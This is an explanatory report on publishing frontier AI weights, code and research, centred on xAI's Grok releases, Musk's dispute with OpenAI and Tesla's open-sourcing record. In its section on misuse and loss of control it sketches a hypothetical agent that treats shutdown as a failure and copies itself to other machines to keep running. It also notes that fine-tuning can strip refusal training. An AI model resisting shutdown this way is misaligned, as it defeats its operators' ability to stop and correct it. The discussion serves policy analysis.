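# Publishing the code, weights and research of frontier AI: Musk's case for openness and the risks of misuse and loss of control

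## What can be published when an AI system is built

Companies that develop advanced AI differ in how much of their work they make public. Some let people use a model only through a website or a paid service. Others let anyone download the model itself, and a few also release the programs and data behind it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2023, has long argued for developing advanced AI in the open. Critics reply that some systems are too dangerous to release to everyone. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. An AI system has several parts that can be published separately, and each lets people outside the company do very different things.

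The example here is Grok-1, a language model whose weights xAI released on 17 March 2024. It is old by the standards of late 2026, but it makes the differences easy to see because xAI published some of its parts and kept others private.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model takes in text, split into words and fragments of words called "tokens", and predicts what comes next. It does this using many layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the strength of the connection. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, which engineers also call parameters. Training software sets these values by starting from arbitrary numbers and adjusting them slightly whenever the model predicts badly, over an enormous number of examples.

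The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. In post-training, developers refine the base model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, and this is usually when they teach it to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they build a product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

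The version of Grok-1 that xAI published came from the middle of this process. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), it was the raw base model from the end of pre-training in October 2023, without fine-tuning for dialogue or anything else.

### What each part gives to a recipient

A research paper describes how the designers arranged the network, what they tried in training and what helped. Readers gain ideas and avoid some failed experiments. To build a model from those ideas, they must still write the software, gather the data and pay for the training run, so papers help rival laboratories much more than they help hobbyists.

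Publishing training code, the programs that turn data and computing power into weights, saves others from having to write that software. xAI trained Grok-1 with its own code, built on JAX (a Google library for numerical computing) and the programming language Rust, and did not include that code in the release. With it, an individual could have trained small models on a few chips, but training a frontier model takes far more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training xAI's later Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 16,000 years for that.

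If the training data is published, outsiders can search it for things that are hard to establish from the model alone, such as private information, copyrighted books, or questions from the tests on which the developer reports scores. Searching the data takes storage and ordinary computers, though training a model on it still takes a warehouse of chips. xAI did not publish the training data for Grok-1. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that xAI disclosed little about it beyond "a large amount of text data".

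Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training run, because the weights are its product. The Grok-1 download is about 318 GB, which is roughly what 314 billion weights should occupy at one byte each, the format offered on xAI's *Grok-1* download page. Willison estimated that running the model takes about 320 GB of memory on graphics chips, which means several data-centre chips in one machine. Few households own such a machine, but a university department can buy one and anyone with a credit card can rent one.

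Grok-1 uses a "mixture of experts" design. Its network contains eight expert sub-networks, and the software picks two of them for each token, so only about a quarter of the weights are used in any one step. This reduces the computation needed to run the model but not the memory, since the next token may need different experts and all eight have to stay loaded.

A recipient of weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of one's own examples, can adapt a model to legal drafting or to a minority language, and it can equally undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. It needs more computing power than running the model does, though a tiny fraction of what pre-training took. Another use is distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions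 researchers who managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. (Distillation needs only outputs, so it works on closed models too, where the host can at least try to detect it.)

Open models have grown larger since Grok-1. The French company Mistral has released the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, about three times as many as Grok-1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. It concludes that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right at the time of release, but hardware gets cheaper and the files stay available.

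Weights are useless without inference code, the software that loads them and feeds text through the network. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Grok-1 meets that standard. The code that xAI published with it does little more than load the weights and produce sample text. xAI warned that part of the code is inefficient because it was kept simple so that people could check the model's correctness. The computing power needed to run a model depends on its weights, since the inference code itself needs almost none.

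An agent harness is software that builds a model's input, runs its tool calls and lets it act on a computer. With a harness, a model that could otherwise only write text can search the web, edit files and work through a long task. Someone who receives a harness can attach it to any suitable model, and can run the harness on a laptop even if the model runs on a company's servers. The Grok-1 release did not include a harness.

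Evaluation results are scores from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They let a buyer, a regulator or a rival compare models without running them. Checking the results is harder because it requires access to the model, the test questions and enough computing power to rerun the tests.

### Why weights cannot be read like source code

Inference code, training code and harnesses are ordinary source code, which people write in languages that other people can read. If a program blocks payments above a certain sum, a reviewer can search for the line that sets the limit, see what triggers it and change it.

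A file of 314 billion numbers contains nothing like the readable instructions in source code. Each behaviour arises from a vast number of weights acting together, and no single weight holds a fact or a rule. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed Linux, developers can read and modify its source, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it. Large language models acquire their behaviour in training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run with the same result.

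Researchers study weights by experiment. They run the model on chosen inputs, record the activity inside it, alter something and observe what changes. Some of this work is impossible without the weights, so publishing them does open a model to inspection. But this inspection is slower and less conclusive than reading a program, so open weights don't make an AI system as transparent as open source code makes a program.

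### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of open source software. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) requires more than visible code. Among its ten criteria, the licence must let anyone modify and redistribute the program, and must not exclude any person, group or field of use, including business. The source code must also be in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", which rules out deliberately scrambled code.

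For AI it was unclear what the preferred form would be, and in 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition to settle the matter. An open source AI system must leave people free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and for a system built by machine learning the release must include three things:

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
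- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The last requirement is a compromise. Developers must share the training data they can legally share, but may describe the rest instead. The organisation wanted open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids passing on patient records. Critics of the compromise think a system is not open source while any of its training data stays hidden. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

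Even with the compromise, few models qualify. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Grok failed, as did models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Grok-1, then the only version with public weights, had an approved licence, so it must have failed because its training code and data description were missing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data information the definition requires, though it also cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

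In everyday use, people loosely call open-weight models "open source". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) called the open-weight Grok-1 "fully Open Source", and Musk used the same term for a later open-weight model with a much stricter licence.

### A permissive licence and a restricted one

xAI released Grok-1's weights and code under a standard permissive licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). In August 2025 it released the weights of a second model, which Musk called Grok 2.5 and xAI's *Grok 2* download page calls Grok 2, under terms of its own. The table compares the Apache terms with the xAI Community License as xAI (2025) revised it that November.

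| | Apache License 2.0 (Grok-1) | xAI Community License (Grok 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Perpetual and irrevocable | Revocable; ends at once on a breach |
| Commercial use | Free | Only within xAI's acceptable use policy |
| Training other AI models | Free | Forbidden, apart from fine-tuning xAI's own model |
| Duties when passing it on | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Include the licence and a copyright notice, display "Powered by xAI" |
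| After termination | Only patent rights can lapse, if the user sues over patents | Stop all use and delete all copies |

The ban on training other models matters most to competitors, because it covers distillation. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* quotes the engineer Tim Kellogg, who called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". One clause bars people from using the model's outputs to train general-purpose models, but another states that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. Either way, a licence that prohibits a field of use does not meet the open source definition. The release also omitted material other than the weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) entry records weights for the finished model but no training code, paper or information about the data.

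### Why a release is final

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but they cannot reach copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. xAI also offered Grok-1 as a torrent, in which downloaders share pieces of the file with one another, so deleting the original would leave other copies in circulation. Licences make only a limited difference. Under Apache 2.0, xAI gave up the legal right to recall Grok-1. It kept that right with Grok 2.5, but it has no means of finding the copies, and a criminal would ignore any legal demand.

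Faults are harder to fix once a model's weights have been published. When the host of a closed model discovers a fault, it can replace the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version. The publisher of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. The host of a closed model can also filter requests and close accounts, but these safeguards don't apply to downloaded copies.

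Ordinary open source software also has this problem, in a milder form. People who run a web server with a security hole generally want the fix, since the hole endangers them. But if a model's fault is that it will help someone attack a third party, a person who has the old copy may prefer to keep it.

### Misuse and loss of control

The case for withholding rests on two separate worries, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system does what that person wants. A criminal group might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it until it no longer refuses, and have it search a hospital's software for ways in. Judging a particular release requires knowing its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what the group could already do with existing models, tools and information.

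Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or users and people cannot correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company sets an agent to keep its servers running. The agent treats a shutdown as another failure to prevent, so it copies itself to machines elsewhere and keeps running after staff switch off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Safeguards against misuse would do little in this case because there was no harmful request for the model to refuse.

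## What Musk has argued and what his companies have released

Musk's case for openness began with a worry about Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, the best-known laboratory working towards general AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a new laboratory in June, and Musk agreed. It would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

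### OpenAI's founding promises

Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a non-profit they would co-chair, on 11 December 2015. In the founding statement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) carried the same day, the founders said that they and other donors had committed $1 billion. They wrote that it was hard to predict how much AI could damage society, and that they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

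OpenAI's founders made weaker promises about openness than the later quarrel suggests. They said they would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions, and strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers and code. In OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed that month, they pledged to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". They did not promise to publish everything or specify in writing when open-sourcing would be applicable.

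The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes an interview from the time in which Musk said more bluntly that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no single person or small group can have "AI superpower". The interviewer objected that a villain could use open AI too. Altman answered that most people are decent, and that many AI systems in many hands would probably restrain the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of one system far more powerful than the rest, since nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or the wrong person got hold of it.

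That argument covers both misuse and loss of control. It assumes that people with roughly equal AI can stop an attack about as easily as someone else can launch one, and neither man defended that assumption at length.

### The email of January 2016

Within weeks, a correspondent whose name is omitted from the published emails told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and sent him an essay on the subject from the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk passed this on to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied on 2 January 2016.

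Sutskever took seriously the essay's main scenario, a "hard takeoff" in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If that happened, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk's entire reply was "Yup".

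OpenAI cut a parenthesis in the same email from the main text of its own account, but VentureBeat quotes it. There, Sutskever added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Researchers like to publish, so an open laboratory could hope to attract people even if Google could offer them more money. Sutskever gave a hiring reason for being open at first and a safety reason for closing later. Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he thought about either reason, though he evidently did not object to the plan.

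### The break with OpenAI and the lawsuit

When Musk and OpenAI parted two years later, the dispute was about money and control. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and by the end of that year they and Musk had agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding while they argued. The others refused. He then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left in February 2018, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. According to a later OpenAI timeline, he had registered a public benefit corporation named "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc." in September 2017. OpenAI published both accounts to win a lawsuit, so the emails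 in them deserve more weight than the narrative around them. Neither account gives openness as a cause of the split.

Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024. He alleged that the founders had agreed to make the technology open source, subject only to safety considerations, and not to keep it secret for commercial reasons. His complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), alleged that OpenAI had instead become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI replied on 5 March by publishing the 2016 email. It argued that Musk had always understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

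The email rebuts only part of that complaint. It is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise of openness, but Musk's complaint made an exception for safety, and safety was Sutskever's reason for becoming less open. A person could accept secrecy for safety and still object to secrecy for profit. OpenAI seems to have had both motives by 2023, when it withheld the design of its model GPT-4 and cited both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications.

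No court has ruled on any of this. Musk dropped the first suit and filed another in federal court in August 2024. By the time of the trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. Both concerned what had happened to a charity's assets, and neither would have required the jury to decide whether OpenAI should publish its models. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Musk asked the court to remove Altman, unwind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and order that up to $134 billion go to its non-profit arm. His lawyer told the jury that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had sued only after founding a competitor.

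The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that it had publicly created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019.

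Musk announced an appeal the next day. He calls the verdict a "calendar technicality" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) and complains that nobody decided the merits. That is true, since the verdict form dealt only with timing, but his prospects still look poor. The jury decided when he should have known as a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer, according to Fortune (2026). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks such findings are very rarely open to appeal. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

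### What Musk promised and what came out

After founding xAI, Musk had his own models to publish or withhold. The table also covers X, formerly Twitter, the social network he bought in 2022.

| Item | Promise | Release and terms | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024: within the week | 17 March 2024: weights and inference code, Apache License 2.0 | 5 months after pre-training ended |
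| Grok 2.5 | February 2025: once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months | August 2025: weights, xAI Community License | About a year |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: in about six months. Reaffirmed February 2026 | No reported release by early December 2026 | 22 months in December 2026 |
| X's recommendation code | March 2023, and again in January 2026 for a new version | Part of the code in 2023 (GNU Affero General Public License); new version in January 2026 (Apache License 2.0) | |
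| Grok Build, a coding assistant | | Source code, July 2026 | |
| All of X's code | July 2026: "no exceptions" | Musk gave no date | |

Grok-1 is the most generous of these releases, because the model was recent and the licence was permissive. The timing also suited Musk in his dispute with OpenAI. He had just sued the company for being closed. OpenAI published the "Yup" email on 5 March, and xAI released Grok-1 twelve days later.

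When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI's general approach was to open each model once its successor was fully out. The next model xAI opened was Grok 2.5, that August, under the company's own, stricter licence. xAI had already launched Grok 4 by then, so the opened model was two generations behind.

Grok 3 should have followed in about February 2026. TechBriefly reports that Musk was asked on X that month whether he would open it and replied "Yes". News coverage since then shows no sign of the weights, and a new Grok download would attract attention within hours, so xAI has very probably missed its date by about ten months. It would not be the only developer to do so, as Mozilla's September 2026 ranking of leading models had a separate label for "weights promised, not shipped".

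Musk made his broadest promise under pressure, after security researchers found in July 2026 that Grok Build had been uploading users' private code to xAI's servers without clearly telling them. *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026) reported that he responded by pledging to publish all of X's code. He did not explain how X would treat its security systems or commercial technology. Researchers had already complained that X's earlier releases left out AI components that influence which posts people see, so publishing all of it would be a real change. On 23 November the French technology site Goodtech still described Musk's support for open code at X and xAI as a series of promises.

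(The name "Grok Build" has since acquired a second meaning. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, also bought the programming tool Cursor that August and later renamed it Grok Build, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, explains. The code in the table belongs to the earlier product.)

### Whether any current Grok model is open

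In August 2026 Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes as its flagship. On 20 November Musk wrote on X, "We aren't serving open source models", which is the best evidence that none of the models the company serves is open. The newest Grok with public weights therefore appears to be Grok 2.5, which dates from 2024.

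Musk was replying to a news report about Cursor. A US House committee inquiry had questioned the company about its use of Chinese models, and Cursor had said it was considering phasing them out. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (the title translates Musk's remark) points out that Cursor offers several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi and DeepSeek, and built its own coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5. X users proposed a correction to Musk's post.

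Musk had a defence under the strict meaning of open source, since open-weight models seldom meet the formal definition. But Grok 2.5 does not meet it either, and he had called that model open source. He switched from the loose meaning to the strict one once the label had changed from a compliment to a political liability.

In the same month, Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, where people download the Grok weights, publicly appealed to Musk to open Grok. Musk's remark about Cursor does not suggest that he agreed, though he addressed it to someone else. Many developers near the frontier publish current models. In Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

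### Four different reasons

Musk has defended openness on several grounds over the years, and they call for different things.

Musk's 2015 argument was about the danger of one company or person holding AI that nobody else can match. If that is the danger, the remedy is to give everyone else something comparable, and a model that is a year or two old does this poorly. While SpaceXAI runs Grok 4.6 and the public has Grok 2.5, the gap that worried Musk in 2015 still exists, and his own company benefits from it.

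Competition is much easier to achieve than wide distribution of AI. Musk told OpenAI in 2018 that Google needed a serious rival, and he wanted Tesla to become one. A rival laboratory can check Google's power without publishing anything. If Musk mainly wants competition, a closed Grok serves that purpose well, and perhaps better than an open one, because a company that gives away its best model has less to sell and more trouble paying for the next. In OpenAI's founding emails, Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first and also wanted a "distributed" future, and in 2015 nobody had to choose between the two.

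Musk most often says he publishes X's code to earn trust. When he announced the first release in March 2023, he predicted that it would be "incredibly embarrassing at first" and added, "Most importantly, we hope to earn your trust". The July 2026 pledge follows the same logic. Users had caught one of his products doing something they had not agreed to, and he offered to let them look for themselves. They can only do so if the published code is complete and matches what the company actually runs. A partial release can mislead readers who take it for the whole.

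Musk also expects inspection to improve the product. He said in the same 2023 post that people would discover "many silly things" in the code and that Twitter would patch them as they were found. This is the usual argument for open source software. It is strongest for ordinary code, such as X's or a coding assistant's, and weaker for Grok's weights, which nobody can read like source code. Applied to AI safety, the argument would favour publishing training code, data descriptions and test results along with the weights. xAI has published the weights of some models but hardly any of the other material.

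### Openness beside the warnings

Over the same years, Musk has been one of the best-known people warning that AI could be catastrophic. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI the same month. In April 2026 he told the Oakland court that AI could kill everyone, but the judge then ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Later that year he spoke in favour of slowing AI development and proposed that rival laboratories test one another's models.

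These views are in tension with his case for openness. Anyone who wants the field to slow down has a reason not to give every developer a working frontier model and its training code, since that would bring more competitors close to the frontier. Sutskever made a similar point in 2016, and Musk agreed.

Someone could reconcile these positions by arguing that concentrated power is the greater danger while AI is weak, that uncontrolled spread becomes the greater danger as AI grows stronger, and that developers should therefore publish older models and hold back new ones. xAI's releases roughly fit that view, but Musk has explained the delay differently. He told people to wait until the next model was "mature and stable", which is a product consideration. A policy based on danger would also compare each model with a risk threshold, whereas xAI's rule depends on the model's place in the product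 line. Under that rule, a dangerous model would become eligible for release as soon as its successor was working well.

### Principle or commercial interest

Musk's record offers some evidence that he means what he says about openness. He argued for spreading AI widely in 2015, eight years before he had an AI company to promote, and had already opened Tesla's patents to others in 2014. He gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars when it was a non-profit with nothing to sell. Grok-1 cost a great deal to train, and xAI gave it away on terms that let competitors use it freely and permanently. Publishing X's recommendation code exposed the company to ridicule, as he had predicted. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he asked for any damages to go to its non-profit arm, which suggests that money was not his only motive, although winning would also have crippled a competitor.

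There is more evidence for the other reading, and it is more recent. In 2017 Musk tried to take personal control of OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of one person holding "AI superpower". He did not sue OpenAI for being closed until he had a rival company. Since Grok-1, his releases have come later and offered older models with more restrictions, while xAI grew into a business that SpaceX valued at $250 billion when buying it. Two of his boldest gestures, the Grok-1 release and the pledge to publish all of X's code, came within days or weeks of public criticism.

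His companies have also used other developers' models without offering the same in return. Asked under cross-examination in April 2026 whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok, Musk said that this was general practice in the industry and, when pressed, answered "Partly". Grok 2.5's licence forbids others to use that model to train competing ones. Cursor's model began as an open-weight release from a Chinese laboratory. In December 2026, SpaceX signed a new deal to keep OpenAI's closed models in the renamed product.

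Musk probably acts from both principle and commercial interest. Principle helps explain why he publishes anything at all, since he could have kept Grok-1 private and faced nothing worse than a charge of hypocrisy. Commercial interest better predicts what he publishes and when. xAI released Grok-1 when it was well behind the leading models and the release helped Musk in a public fight. It has so far released later Grok weights only once the model was no longer its best product. Until Musk publishes a model that competitors would have paid a lot for, it is impossible to tell from his releases how much he would give up for openness.

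## Open car software as a precedent

Tesla has a longer record of openness than xAI. Since 2014, Musk or Tesla has announced that outsiders could use Tesla's patents, some of its Linux-based code, its vehicle security software, the files for its first car, and the designs and software of two later ones. Cars are a useful comparison for AI because faults in their software can kill people, so publishing it is a safety question as well as a commercial one.

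### The patent pledge of 2014

In *All Our Patent Are Belong To You* (2014), Musk promised that Tesla would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who "in good faith, wants to use our technology". He explained that Tesla had taken out patents because it feared the big carmakers would copy its cars and overwhelm it, but they had hardly bothered with electric cars. He saw petrol cars as Tesla's real competition and thought shared technology would help everyone trying to replace them. Tesla held 203 patents at the end of 2013 and had another 280 pending, according to Physics Today's *Elon Musk acts to promote open-source electric-car development* (2014).

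Tesla's pledge let rivals use its patents but gave them no new information. Patent offices publish patents in full, so anyone could already read how the inventions worked. Tesla kept its drawings, software and unpatented know-how private.

Musk did not define "good faith" in the post. James Love, a patent lawyer whom Korosec (2014), in *The one asterisk on Tesla's patent giveaway*, interviewed, pointed out that Tesla could still sue anyone it thought was acting otherwise. Tesla has since published a definition, which Wang (2025), in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, reproduces. A company loses its protection if it or an affiliate does any of the following:

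- asserts a patent or other intellectual property right against Tesla, or a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology;
- challenges a Tesla patent, or helps someone else do so;
- sells a knock-off of a Tesla product, or materially helps someone who does.

A large carmaker that relied on a single Tesla patent would have to stop enforcing its own electric-vehicle patents against anyone in the industry, which is a lot to give up. It might not get much certainty in return, since *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law journal note, argues that Tesla's pledge is probably not an enforceable contract.

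Tesla has gone to court over its patents at least once since then. In 2019 CAP-XX, an Australian maker of supercapacitors (devices that store and release charge quickly), sued Maxwell Technologies, which Tesla had just bought. In July 2023 Tesla sued CAP-XX over two electrode patents that had come from Maxwell (Tesla, 2023). Wang describes this as Tesla enforcing the good-faith condition, but Tesla did not mention the pledge in its complaint. It cited CAP-XX's earlier suit, said it was suing to protect its intellectual property, and added that CAP-XX had refused its offer of a licence. CAP-XX had probably forfeited any protection by suing first, so the case doesn't show that Tesla broke its pledge. The companies later settled on confidential terms (Alliance News, *Cap-XX shares soar after settlement with Tesla in patent litigation*).

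Wang also tried to measure the pledge's effects by comparing changes in Tesla's patents with those at other firms between 2009 and 2019. Later inventions that cited Tesla's patents became more similar to Tesla's technology, but their number did not rise meaningfully. Tesla's own patenting rose by over 130% with no matching rise in new inventions, apparently because it was patenting the same inventions in more countries. Wang suspects that the good-faith condition deterred other companies. A study of one company can't settle that, but an older case that Wang cites gives the idea some support. In 1956 the US government made Bell Labs license all its patents free of charge, with no such condition, and innovation increased in many industries outside telecommunications.

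### Code that Tesla already owed

Tesla's next act of openness was legally required. Its cars run on Linux and BusyBox, two free programs licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes such a program in compiled form, which a machine can run but people cannot easily read, must also offer the source code. Tesla sold the Model S without offering it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that enforces the GPL, first raised this with the company in June 2013.

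Tesla published some of the code five years later, in May 2018. Electrek's *Tesla releases some of its software to comply with open source licences* (2018) quotes the company's email describing the release. The files included the Linux kernel source for the Autopilot computer and for the touchscreen system of the Model S and Model X, and material for building the Autopilot computer's system image. They did not include the Autopilot software that drives the car.

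Writing for the Conservancy, Kühn and Sandler (2018) welcomed the release in *Congratulations to Tesla on Their First Public Step Toward GPL Compliance* but said the source was still incomplete. The GPL also requires the scripts that control how a program is compiled and installed, so that owners can install modified versions on their own machines. A hacker known as verygreen told Electrek that the code would help owners building their own features and researchers looking for bugs. The security firm Pen Test Partners was taking apart a Tesla's software when the kernel source came out, but says in *Reverse engineering the Tesla firmware update process* that the source did not help much.

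### The promise at DEF CON

In August 2018 Musk spoke to about 100 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He then tweeted that Tesla planned to open-source its vehicle security software "for free use by other car makers", and called this "extremely important to a safe self-driving future for all". Highways Magazine, citing CNBC, reports that he wanted to show that Tesla put security ahead of protecting its intellectual property.

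Musk's safety argument rests on the danger of what he called a "fleet-wide hack", which he had described to US state governors in July 2017. A connected car takes commands and new software from its manufacturer's servers, so an intruder who controls those servers may be able to reach every car at once, whereas a car thief normally has to break into cars one at a time. Electrek's *Tesla plans to open-source its vehicle security software for free* quotes his example of a prankster who sends all the self-driving Teslas in America to Rhode Island.

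Publishing the security code could reduce that danger in two ways. Outside experts could find holes before criminals did, and carmakers with weak security could adopt Tesla's code instead of writing something worse. But if many carmakers ran the same software, one undiscovered hole would expose all their fleets at once, and attackers could study the published code too.

Tesla does not appear to have kept the promise. It had 64 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026. They include a tool for sending commands to vehicles and liblithium, a small cryptography library that Tesla posted in 2021 under the permissive Apache License 2.0, according to Ecosyste.ms. Another carmaker could build the library into its own system, but it would still have to design the rest of its defences. No fuller release has been reported in the more than eight years since Musk's tweet, and a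 release meant for the whole industry would very likely have been noticed. Futurism's *Elon Musk Wants All Autonomous Cars to Be as Secure as Tesla's* raised the question of whether the code would ever appear in 2018.

### How outsiders found the holes anyway

When Musk spoke to the governors, Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, had already hacked the whole Tesla fleet. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how he went looking for flaws in the company's network in early 2017. He chained several small ones together and reached a store of server software that included a copy of "Mothership", the server through which Tesla communicates with its cars. By studying the copy and probing the live server, he found a bug that let him pose as any car whose identification number he had. He could look those numbers up in Tesla's database.

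Hughes reported this to Tesla's head of software security, Aaron Sigel, in March 2017. To prove it, he asked Sigel, who was in California, for the number of a nearby Tesla. From his home in North Carolina, he then moved the car using Summon, a feature that lets an owner move a parked car a few dozen feet by remote control. Tesla fixed the main bug within hours and the rest of the chain within days, and paid Hughes $50,000.

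A year earlier, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab had taken control of a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. Tesla patched the hole within ten days. It also began requiring a cryptographic signature on new software, so that its cars would reject code from anyone else.

These cases support Musk's belief in outside inspection, but neither depended on published source code. Hughes broke in and took Tesla's software, and reading it helped him, but it would have helped a criminal just as much. The story ended well because Hughes chose to report the bug, Tesla had a scheme for rewarding him, and the fault was on a server that Tesla could repair the same night.

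Tesla still lets researchers inspect its cars' software by permission. Under the terms in its *Product Security*, researchers apply for approval and register a car. They may then attack the security of certain systems, working from compiled software. Tesla promises not to sue them or call the police, provided they give it reasonable time to fix a flaw before publishing.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the public hears mostly what the company and its approved researchers choose to say. Early in 2026 a US Senate committee asked Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, whether anyone had ever been able to take control of the company's vehicles. He replied, "The answer is simply no." Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* contradicted him by citing Hughes and Keen, whose work was already public. It also noted that there is no evidence that malicious hackers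 have done the same, which counts in favour of Tesla's approach.

### The Roadster files

On 22 November 2023 Musk announced that "all design & engineering" of the original Roadster, the sports car that Tesla built from 2008 to 2012, was "now fully open source". He added, "Whatever we have, you now have."

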